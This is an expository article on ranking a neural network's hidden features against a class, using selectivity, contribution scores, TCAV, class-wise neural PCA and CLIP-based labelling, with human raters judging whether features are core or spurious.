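# Ranking a network's hidden features against a class and refining the explanation with human feedback

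## Hidden features, classes and the feedback loop

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list. Researchers often use the list from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes (such as "hummingbird", "freight car" and "band aid") and about 1,300 training images for each. A text classifier does the same with documents, for example labelling a restaurant review "positive" or "negative". Modern classifiers of both kinds are usually neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes down the rules it uses to decide. The weights store whatever regularities the network learned, in a form that people can't read directly.

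Between its input and its answer, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which track things a person would recognise, such as a beak, a patch of grass or a phrase of praise. One way to explain how the network recognises a class is to rank these internal features by how closely they match the class, show the top few to people, and use their answers to correct the explanation or the network itself. It is hard to know how much weight to give people's agreement, because a person can recognise a feature without knowing what the network does with it.

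### From an input to a class score

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, a layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each spot. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches (196 of them in the common ViT-B/16 model) and computes a list of activations for each patch. Early layers of a convolutional network respond to edges and outlines, while deeper ones respond to more meaningful content such as ears or heads, as Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues describe in *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024).

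The network condenses all this into a single list of numbers in its last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer because only the output layer follows it. In ResNet-50, a widely studied convolutional network, the list has 2,048 entries.

The final step is plain arithmetic. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write it like this for an input $x$ and a class $k$:

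$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of entry $j$ in the last hidden layer, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects this entry to class $k$, and $b_k$ is the constant bias term. The logit $f_k(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $k$. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

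Text classifiers have the same kind of final layer. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained small networks with only 30 entries in the last hidden layer to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. One entry responded to phrases that included the word "delicious", and its weights were 0.137 for the positive class and −0.135 for the negative class. If that entry has an activation of 2 on a review, it adds 0.274 to the positive logit and subtracts 0.27 from the negative one.

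Because the logit is a sum, each entry's share of it is exact: weight times activation. The sum gives no clue, however, to what an entry responds to. An activation comes out of a long chain of nonlinear steps, and it arrives without a name. People come into the procedure mainly to supply the names. (For features in earlier layers even the exact shares are missing, because later layers transform the activations again before they reach the logit. There researchers have to approximate or experiment.)

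### What counts as a feature

A hidden feature is anything inside the network that a researcher can measure on an input and rank. It may be a single neuron (one entry in a layer), a channel, or a cluster of channels that respond to the same region. It may also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, or a latent from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

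To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually look at its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the five strongest photographs all show wire fencing, the feature probably detects wires. The images can also be ambiguous. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) show a feature whose heatmap, an overlay marking the pixels that matter for it, covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. When they altered the image to increase the feature's activation, the wires grew more prominent, which showed that the feature detected wires.

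Singla and Feizi also define two terms that much of the later work relies on. A core feature responds to something that is always part of the class object. A spurious feature responds to something that tends to appear with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". Inspecting the weights cannot settle whether fingers are part of a band aid, so someone with knowledge of the world has to decide.

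Neuhaus and colleagues use the words more narrowly. A bird feeder is only a *correlated* feature of the class "hummingbird" if feeders often appear with hummingbirds but also occur without them. It becomes *spurious* once the classifier uses it as a sign of the class, and *harmful* if a feeder with no bird in the picture is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird". These distinctions are useful because people also use context to become surer of what they see, and a classifier that does the same isn't necessarily broken.

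Explanations of this kind are post-hoc, meaning they describe a trained network without modifying or retraining it. A local explanation covers one input, such as which features pushed a particular photograph towards "hummingbird". A global explanation, at the level of a class, covers how the network recognises hummingbirds in general. Global explanations are usually produced by averaging local ones over many images, which can hide features that matter in only some of them. A feeder feature may be the largest contributor in a photograph with a feeder, but it can rank much lower in the class average because most of the photographs have no feeder.

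### The loop in five steps

A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has just over two million feature-class pairs, far too many to show to people. Singla and Feizi kept five features per class. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended this to all 1,000 classes, which made 5,000 pairs, and human raters judged 630 of them spurious. The ranking selected only about one pair in 400 and nobody judged the rest, so the results depend heavily on how the ranking works.

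In its full form the procedure goes as follows.

1. **Pick the units.** Decide which layer to look at and whether to rank neurons, channels, clusters, directions or latents.
2. **Score them against the class.** A resemblance score measures how closely a feature matches the class, from its activations or from a comparison with the class name. A contribution score measures how much the feature adds to the class logit.
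3. **Test the ranking.** Switch a top-ranked feature off and measure what changes in the output (this is ablation), or find inputs that contain only the feature and see what the network answers.
4. **Ask people.** Raters look at top-activating examples and answer a question, such as whether the highlighted thing belongs to the main object or which class it suits.
5. **Revise and repeat.** Correct the feature's name or place in the explanation, or change the network so that it stops using the feature. Then run the ranking again.

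Few studies run all five steps, or run them in this order. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had so few features that they could ask about every one. Step five can mean renaming a feature, which leaves the network unchanged, or disabling it and retraining the output layer, which produces a different network that the old explanation no longer describes.

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) relay design principles for loops like this one in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. Explanations should be faithful and as complete as possible without overwhelming the user, and the user's changes should be easy to reverse. The researchers acknowledge that these principles conflict, and they found no general method that satisfies all of them. For example, showing a rater only five of 2,048 features avoids overwhelming them but leaves the explanation incomplete.

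People run the loop for different reasons. An auditor wants to know what a finished network relies on before anyone trusts it with real work, and both large ImageNet studies are audits. A debugger already suspects a fault, perhaps because the training data were scarce or biased, and wants to remove it, which was the motive behind *FIND*. Others only want a readable name for each part of the network, for later use. Teso and colleagues take their opening example from EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users the words it treated as signs of work or personal mail and let them adjust the weights. The same person inspected, judged and corrected the model. Singla and Feizi's study split the work between the researchers, who chose the units and the scores, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged the pictures without seeing the network's weights.

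### Resembling the class, serving it, and deserving to

A ranking can easily conflate three properties of a feature. The feature may *resemble* the class, meaning it responds strongly to images of the class or its name is close to the class name. The network may *use* the feature for the class, so that activating the feature raises the class logit and removing it lowers the logit. People may also *approve* of the feature, meaning they think a good classifier should use it.

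Resemblance, use and approval differ for the bird feeder. It moderately resembles the class "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder visible in 15% of the training photographs for the class and a part of it in another 15%, so most of the photographs show no feeder. There is strong evidence that networks use it. Four ImageNet networks classified photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them as "hummingbird", including pictures in which bees sat on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class of its own. The feeder has no approval, because it is garden equipment.

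Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found the same feeder in a different kind of network, a ViT-B/16. They examined the network with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that also models how features in one layer feed those in later layers. For each feature, they compared how often it was active together with the network's main feature for the class and how strongly the two were connected. "Bird feeder" was strongly connected to the main feature but rarely active with it. A list sorted by co-activation alone would therefore have placed it low, and an auditor reading from the top might never have reached it.

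The reverse also happens. Imagine a feature that responds to feathers. It would be active on almost every hummingbird photograph and nobody would object to it, but it would also be active on every other bird, so it could do little to tell a hummingbird from a jay. Chen and colleagues call such features non-discriminative. They measured how much the difference matters in CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions. Over 50 random ImageNet classes its accuracy was 0.60. When they replaced ten features per class with their average values, choosing the ten by co-activation, accuracy fell to 0.50. Choosing by connection strength alone gave 0.48, and choosing by the product of the two gave 0.22. So the features that most often accompany a class are a poor guide to the ones the network needs, although a bare connection weight does hardly better. (The paper itself warns that its graphs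 don't fully capture causal relations.)

Text has the same problem. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86). *UNMASK* (2026) uses this figure to argue that a statistical association between a word and a label in the data doesn't show that a model trained on that data relies on the word.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines two standard terms for the quality of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the network computes. An explanation can have either without the other. A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same two terms.

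Approval also differs from plausibility, and confusing the two causes trouble once people start answering questions. Suppose a rater sees "bird feeder" near the top of the list for "hummingbird" and rejects it. The rater may think the explanation is wrong because no sensible classifier would use feeders, or may accept the explanation and think the network has a fault. The first complaint calls for a new ranking and the second for a repaired network, but the rater may click the same button for either. This classifier does rely on feeders, so the first complaint would be mistaken. Removing the feeder from the list would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and the network would still classify feeders as hummingbirds.

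Experiments also give some reason to distinguish these properties in practice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training image classifiers to attend to the right evidence, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut. Two of the methods raised the plausibility of the explanations more consistently than their faithfulness. Another could make the classifier more robust to the shortcut while the faithfulness score fell. The paper also cautions that a more faithful explanation only captures more accurately what the model currently does, which may still be wrong.

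### From naming by hand to automated loops

Early versions of the loop relied on manual work. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) attached a companion network to a bird classifier to reduce 4,096 features to five for each species, and had five annotators group the strongest activations and name the groups. They hoped to find cases where the classifier made the right decision for the wrong reason. Two years later Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues applied the idea to text and used crowd workers' answers to decide which features to switch off. Singla and Feizi studied 232 ImageNet classes in 2021, a 2022 follow-up covered the remaining 768, and Neuhaus and colleagues screened all the classes again for harmful features in a 2023 conference paper. In 2024 Bianchi and colleagues turned the labelling into a game in which players saw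 only the part of a picture that a cluster of channels responded to, guessed the class and typed in what they had recognised it by. By 2026 language models were used for much of this work. In *LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a name for a neuron, checks it against generated images and tries again. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate both the search for candidate features and their description, and the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) revises its descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents until they pass a set of tests. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also uses a model as the rater. A network that handles both images and text judges several altered pictures for each feature, and the majority verdict determines whether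 the feature is relevant or spurious, which is much the same question that Singla and Feizi had paid people to answer.

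## Choosing hidden units and scoring them against a class

A ranked list depends on which units can appear on it and the score used to sort them. Either choice can keep a person from seeing a feature. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the features of the same ResNet-50 in two ways for the class "hummingbird". The bird feeder was missing from the top five single neurons but was among the top five directions they computed from all the neurons together.

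### Single neurons

Single neurons are the easiest units to work with because the network already contains them. In the last hidden layer, each neuron's contribution to a logit can be computed exactly, and anyone who repeats the analysis starts from the same 2,048 units.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem researchers call polysemanticity. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. The usual explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also gives, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. Some cases depend on how we name concepts, since "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or a single one, "aviation". It is harder to find a single concept that covers donuts and carrots.

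Polysemanticity also makes it less reliable to label a neuron from its top-activating examples. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that when a neuron in a Llama language model responded to several concepts, each concept tended to have its own activation range, with limited overlap. A rater who looks at only the five strongest inputs would see only the concept with the highest activation range. Other neurons have no readable meaning. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, in *ChannelExplorer*, cite a count for one layer of VGG, an older convolutional network, in which 193 of 512 channels were not interpretable.

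Singla and Feizi reduced the problem by ranking the neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one trained on images altered slightly to fool it. Neurons in such "robust" networks more often match something a person can see, and altering an image to excite one of them produces a visible change instead of noise. But the robust network is less accurate. In the tables of Neuhaus and colleagues, it classifies 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50. The ranking therefore describes a substitute for the network in actual use, and someone still has to check that both rely on the same features.

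Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, reduced the compute needed to use the stand-in on other data. They kept the robust network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer for each task, which takes minutes. On a dataset of faces, the neurons that mattered for the class "male" included one that responded to suits and ties.

Even when a neuron's meaning is clear, whether it is a core or spurious feature depends on the class. Neuron 595 in the robust network responds to flowers, which makes it a core feature for the class "daisy" and a spurious one for "monarch butterfly".

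### Directions from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a layer's activations on many inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Because a direction draws on all the neurons, it can capture a feature that the network spreads over many of them. The same activations always give the same directions, apart from an arbitrary choice of sign, unless two directions have exactly equal variance.

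*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) points out that PCA is restricted to directions at right angles to each other. A network need not store "feeder" and "red flower" that way, and PCA can't return more directions than there are neurons. It may also combine two properties that tend to vary together into one direction. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, researchers decomposed the 256-dimensional activity of a network for neutrino data with both PCA and a sparse autoencoder. The tenth principal component combined two properties of the signal that the autoencoder had assigned to separate latents. The researchers took the partial agreement between the two methods as a sign that the structure is in the network's activity and doesn't come from the autoencoder.

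### Sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives up the right angles and allows far more units than neurons. For a layer's activity $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The list $z$ holds the latents' activations, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few latents active. A ReLU SAE keeps few latents active by penalizing large activations, while a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each latent $i$ has a direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$.

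If $h$ is the last hidden layer, a latent can get an exact contribution too. Substituting the reconstruction into the formula for the logit of class $k$ gives

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i z_i\,\langle w_k, d_i\rangle + \langle w_k, b_{dec}\rangle + \langle w_k, \varepsilon\rangle + b_k$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. So $\langle w_k, d_i\rangle$ takes the place of the neuron's weight. The term $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and *From What to How* (2025) keeps it explicitly in its decomposition of CLIP's activity. It can move the logit, but it belongs to no latent, so a ranking of latents leaves it out.

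The larger problem is that retraining an SAE changes its dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. They matched the latents of two runs one to one and counted a latent as shared if it and its partner pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42%, and with nine runs about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU ones.

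Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its nearest partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. With a different seed, a rater would not have seen the first latent at all. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity but shouldn't be read as a complete list of the features the network uses.

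Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 0.75, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the model, dictionary size and definition of a match all differ. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to word fragments; "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for the stable ones. Masking unstable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even when the researchers masked four times as many to compensate for their rarity. Unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation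 space, so the runs seem to represent shared content along different axes.

This gives some support to ranking by contribution, because the latents that matter most should also be the most likely to recur. But the evidence comes from next-word prediction in a small language model, and a class logit in an image network may behave differently. For vision, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on CLIP with three seeds each. About 4,000 latents were consistent across seeds in a ReLU SAE, compared with about 9,000 in a new method that solves a separate optimisation problem for every input instead of using one pass through an encoder. The new method takes more computation to train, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

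Their comparison also shows that the choice of dictionary can reorder a ranking even when the network stays the same. One latent of the ReLU SAE responded broadly to beer-related objects. Five latents in the new dictionary pointed in similar directions but responded to narrower things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. If a network used all of these for "beer bottle", the broad latent could top the list while each narrow one ranked well below it.

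Freezing the dictionary before collecting any answers can help keep raters' judgements valid, because a judgement about latent 12,314 no longer applies if retraining puts a different feature at that index. It can also help to prefer latents that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new dictionaries from the most recurrent ones, and, after brief retraining, got reconstructions nearly as good as those from ordinary dictionaries.

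### Selectivity, contribution and contrast

Once the units are fixed, every one of them needs a number for the target class $c$. The simplest resemblance score compares a unit's mean activation on inputs of the class, $m_c$, with its mean activation on all other inputs, $m_o$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_c - m_o}{m_c + m_o}$$

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted this index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They took $m_c$ from whichever class excited the unit most, whereas a class ranking fixes the class in advance. When activations are never negative, the fixed-class version runs from −1 (the unit is active only on other classes) through 0 (no difference) to 1 (the unit is active only on the chosen class). It doesn't suit PCA directions, because their values can be negative and can make the denominator zero.

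Selectivity doesn't measure what the network does with a unit, and researchers disagree about how well it predicts that. Morcos and colleagues found that switching off highly selective channels reduced ImageNet accuracy no more than switching off unselective ones. In networks trained on the small image dataset CIFAR-10, the more selective channels mattered less (a correlation of −0.428). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected to using overall accuracy as the measure. Removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but it can seriously reduce accuracy on a few of them, and selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warned that any test on single units can mislead, because other units may hold the same information. The class-by-class result is the relevant one for ranking features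 against a single class, so selectivity has some use there. Selectivity also varies with the training method. Morcos and colleagues found much lower selectivity in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, though the channels in those networks carried more information about the classes overall.

In the last hidden layer there is no need to guess at use from selectivity, since the weights are available. Singla and Feizi multiplied each neuron's mean activation by its weight to the class:

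$$\text{mean contribution} = w_c\, m_c$$

Singla and Feizi averaged over the training images that the network *predicted* as the class, whatever their labels. Their method replaced an earlier one that ranked neurons by how much they revealed about the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that such a ranking can miss the worst cases, because a network may use a spurious feature to classify every image correctly, leaving no mistakes to analyze. Neuhaus and colleagues report that averaging over the images labeled as the class, instead of those predicted as the class, gives the same top five.

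Mean contribution has a blind spot of its own. A unit that is active on everything gets a high score for every class to which it has a positive weight. Subtracting the activation on other inputs corrects for this:

$$\text{contrastive contribution} = w_c\,(m_c - m_o)$$

If both means cover all the relevant inputs, the sum of these scores over all units equals the difference between the average class logit on the class and the average class logit on everything else. The bias term is the same in both averages, so it cancels.

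The following numbers are invented to show how far the scores can disagree. Suppose four units for "hummingbird" have these mean activations and weights:

| Feature | $m_c$ | $m_o$ | Weight | Selectivity | Mean contribution | Contrastive contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumage | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Feeder | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Red flowers | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
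| Leaves | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The red-flower unit ranks first by selectivity because it is almost inactive on other classes. But its weight is tiny, so the network hardly uses it, and both contribution scores rank it last. On hummingbird pictures, the leaf unit adds an average of 0.90 to the hummingbird logit, nearly a quarter of the four units' total, but it also adds 0.75 to that logit on pictures of other things. The contrastive score therefore reduces its share to about a twentieth of the total.

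Selectivity is the right score for finding which units distinguish the class in the data, regardless of how the network uses them. Mean contribution shows what makes up the logit of a typical hummingbird photograph, and the contrastive version shows what makes that logit higher for hummingbirds than for other pictures. None of these scores shows why the network chose "hummingbird" over a particular rival class. That depends on the difference between the two logits, so the relevant weight is the unit's hummingbird weight minus its weight for the rival. A unit with equal weights to both classes can have the largest contribution to each logit and still do nothing to separate them.

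All of these scores are averages, so they particularly understate the feeder unit's effect in the photographs where it is active. Suppose this invented unit is active only in the 15% of training photographs where a feeder is plainly visible. To reach an overall mean of 0.9, its activation in those photographs must average 6.0, which adds 9.0 to the logit. There it contributes more than five times as much as plumage, although it ranks second in the averaged list.

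### Scores for earlier layers

A unit in an earlier layer has no fixed weight to the class. The usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the class logit $f_c$ changes when the unit's activation $a_j$ rises slightly on a given input $x$:

$$\text{score}_j(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial a_j}\; a_j(x)$$

In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the weight $w_c$, so the formula gives the exact contribution. In earlier layers, it gives an approximation. A channel has a grid of activations, so people sum or average over the grid. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing heatmaps, averages the gradient over the grid to get one weight per channel.

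A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss a unit that matters. Suppose later layers cap a unit's effect, so that any activation above 1 adds exactly 1 to the logit. At an activation of 3, the slope and the score are both zero, but removing the unit would lower the logit by 1. Relevance methods pass the logit back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules, rather than relying on the slope alone. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses one such method, Concept Relevance Propagation, to score every component for a single prediction. The method wasn't yet available for vision transformers, so the paper used a cruder approximation to locate the relevant part of an image in those models.

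Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts from a concept that a person has in mind. For feeders it would work like this:

1. Collect photographs of feeders and a set of random photographs, and record the layer's activations on both.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the feeder side, is the concept activation vector.
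3. For each hummingbird photograph, compute whether a small step along $v$ would raise the hummingbird logit.
4. Report the share of photographs for which it would.

In symbols, with $X_c$ for the set of class images and $\nabla_a f_c(x)$ for the list of gradients at the chosen layer,

$$\text{TCAV}_c = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : \nabla_a f_c(x)\cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues give the example of a zigzag pattern for the class "zebra". The score measures how often the concept raises the logit, but not by how much, so 0.9 means that the concept raises it in 90% of the images, perhaps by very little. The score also makes little sense in the last hidden layer. The gradient there is the same weight vector for every image, so the concept's effect always has the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1.

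Dreyer and colleagues compare TCAV with a linear probe, a classifier that shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. TCAV also measures whether the class logit responds to the concept. Both methods cover only the concepts that somebody thought to test, and text-based scores have the same limit because they require a description of the wanted feature. An auditor who already suspects feeders can check with TCAV, but one who has never thought of them needs a method that proposes candidates.

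### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues designed their method to propose such candidates. It applies PCA to the neurons' contributions to one class instead of to their raw activations.

For a class $k$, the first step multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight to the class. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

Each entry of $\psi_k(x)$ is one neuron's contribution, and the entries add up to the logit minus the bias. Neurons with a weight near zero contribute almost nothing, however much their activations vary.

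Neural PCA next centres the contributions by subtracting $\bar\psi_k$, the average of $\psi_k(x)$ over the training images of the class. It then analyses the difference $\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k$, which is how one photograph's contributions differ from those of the average hummingbird photograph. The subtracted entries of $\bar\psi_k$ are the neurons' mean contributions, essentially the numbers Singla and Feizi used for ranking.

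The covariance matrix of these differences, summed over the set $I_k$ of the class's training images, is

$$C = \sum_{s\in I_k}\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s)-\bar\psi_k\big)^T$$

Its eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$ are the principal directions, one for each of the $D$ neurons. They have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so any difference from the average is a sum of steps along them:

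$$\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k = \sum_{l=1}^{D} v_l\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\, v_l\big\rangle$$

The last step adds up the entries on both sides, because the logit is a sum of entries. Writing $\mathbf 1$ for a list of ones, so that $\langle\mathbf 1, v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, the contribution of component $l$ is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \langle\mathbf 1, v_l\rangle\,\big\langle \psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\, v_l\big\rangle$$

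and the logit becomes

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $\bar f_k$ is the average logit over the class's training images (the sum of the entries of $\bar\psi_k$, plus the bias), so it is the same for every input. The expression equals the logit exactly, and the arbitrary sign of an eigenvector doesn't matter because $v_l$ appears twice in $\alpha_l$. High variance alone doesn't make a component important, because if the entries of $v_l$ sum to zero, the neurons' changes cancel and the component has no effect on the logit.

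The invented feeder example shows what the method gains. Suppose that five neurons each contribute 1.8 to the logit when a photograph contains a feeder, for a total of 9.0, and nothing in the other 85% of photographs. Each neuron's mean contribution is then 0.27, compared with 0.90 for leaves, and none of the five might rank near the top of a list of 2,048 neurons. But the five always rise and fall together. If nothing else varies with them, one principal direction combines all five, and its contribution is 7.65 in photographs with a feeder and −1.35 in the rest. (The negative value means "less feeder than the average hummingbird photograph", not that the network counts a missing feeder as evidence against a hummingbird.) Plumage, by contrast, might add between 1.4 and 1.8 in every photograph. Its mean contribution is larger, but a component for it would never move the logit by more than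 0.2 either way.

In the real network, Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five neurons for "hummingbird" showed similar groups of photographs, while the top five components showed different ones, including the feeder. They explain that neurons chosen for their influence on the mean may not reveal a group that makes up a small part of the training set. They add that several top neurons can respond to the same thing, whereas the components tend to pick out different groups because they are at right angles to each other.

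They checked the second point on all 1,000 classes, using Singla and Feizi's own robust network for both methods. For each class, they compared the five top-activating training images of every neuron or component on the list. For "badger", three of the top five neurons had the same five images. Across all classes, the most repetitive list of neurons contained 28 pairs of identical images, and the most repetitive list of components contained 10. For "groom", four of the five neurons showed nearly the same thing, while three of the components showed, respectively, a bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes. Repeated features take up raters' time as well as places on the list.

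Neuhaus and colleagues, who invented the component method, made this comparison, and the totals for the two methods don't measure the same thing. The neuron ranking led to 630 spurious features in 357 classes, and the component ranking led to 322 in 233 classes. For the component search, they used a different robust network, examined ten components per class instead of five neurons, and accepted only features that seemed harmful. The result for "hummingbird" is more informative because both lists came from the same network and had the same length.

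Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the highest variance, since every component averages exactly zero over the class's training images and the average therefore can't rank them. For each component, they synthesised an image by starting from plain grey and changing it to raise the component's contribution. They then kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. If the network confidently labels a synthetic image "hummingbird" when it shows a feeder and no bird, that strongly suggests the feeder alone is enough to produce the label.

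The feeder component still has the usual weakness of PCA directions. It covers both feeders and red flowers, so the name "bird feeder" is slightly too narrow. When the researchers used the component to sort nine million photographs from another collection, many of the pictures near the top showed red flowers with no hummingbird. The component's synthetic image also shows red flowers, and hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers.

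Centring also hides any cue that appears at the same strength in every training photograph of a class. Such a cue has no variance, so its whole effect goes into the constant $\bar f_k$ and no component shows it. Ranking by mean contribution would put it near the top of the list. Anyone screening a classifier for unknown shortcuts therefore has good reason to show raters the top neurons by mean contribution as well as the top components.

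## Finding features from the name of a class

Someone with a word in mind, such as "hummingbird" or "bird feeder", can search a network for the features that match it. The search ranks features by how closely they match the word, whether or not the network uses them for the class.

### Labelling a feature and searching for one

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, distinguishes two tasks. In the feature-to-concept task, a researcher picks a feature and asks what it means. In the concept-to-feature task, the researcher picks a concept and asks which features represent it.

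Both tasks can use the same table of scores, with a row for each feature and a column for each word. Labelling takes the highest score in a row, and searching takes the highest score in a column. The two can give different answers, as these invented scores show:

| Feature | "hummingbird" | "bird feeder" | "feather" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeder unit | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plumage unit | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

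A search for "hummingbird" returns the feeder unit first, although that unit's best label is "bird feeder". Both units match "hummingbird" fairly well, but neither has it as a label, so an auditor who labelled every feature and then searched the labels for "hummingbird" would find nothing.

### Comparing features with text

Most methods fill in this table with CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers (an embedding) of the same length. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Afterwards, anyone can measure how well a text $t$ fits an image $x$ with the cosine similarity of their embeddings,

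$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to label the neurons of other networks. An older method, Network Dissection, compared each neuron's activity with images in which people had marked every pixel, so it could only find concepts that somebody had already annotated. CLIP-Dissect needs a list of words and a set of unlabelled "probing" images:

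1. Compute how well each word fits each probing image according to CLIP.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record each neuron's average activation on each image.
3. Give the neuron the word whose pattern of fit across the images best matches the neuron's pattern of activation.

The choice of matching rule in the third step makes a large difference. Plain cosine similarity between the two patterns worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The rule that worked best refines the following score, where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate neuron $k$ most strongly:

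$$\text{score}(t,k)=\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

The first term is high when CLIP gives the word $t$ a high probability for all the images in $B_k$. The second term favours words that are unlikely in general, so that a word like "photo" isn't chosen just because it suits almost any picture. $\lambda$ controls the strength of this preference. In the refined version, images can belong to $B_k$ to different degrees.

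Oikarinen and Weng designed the score to compare words for one neuron. Using it to compare neurons for one word requires image sets of the same size, because $\log p(t\mid B_k)$ adds a negative term for every image in $B_k$. Otherwise, a neuron with 100 images would score lower than an equally good match with 20.

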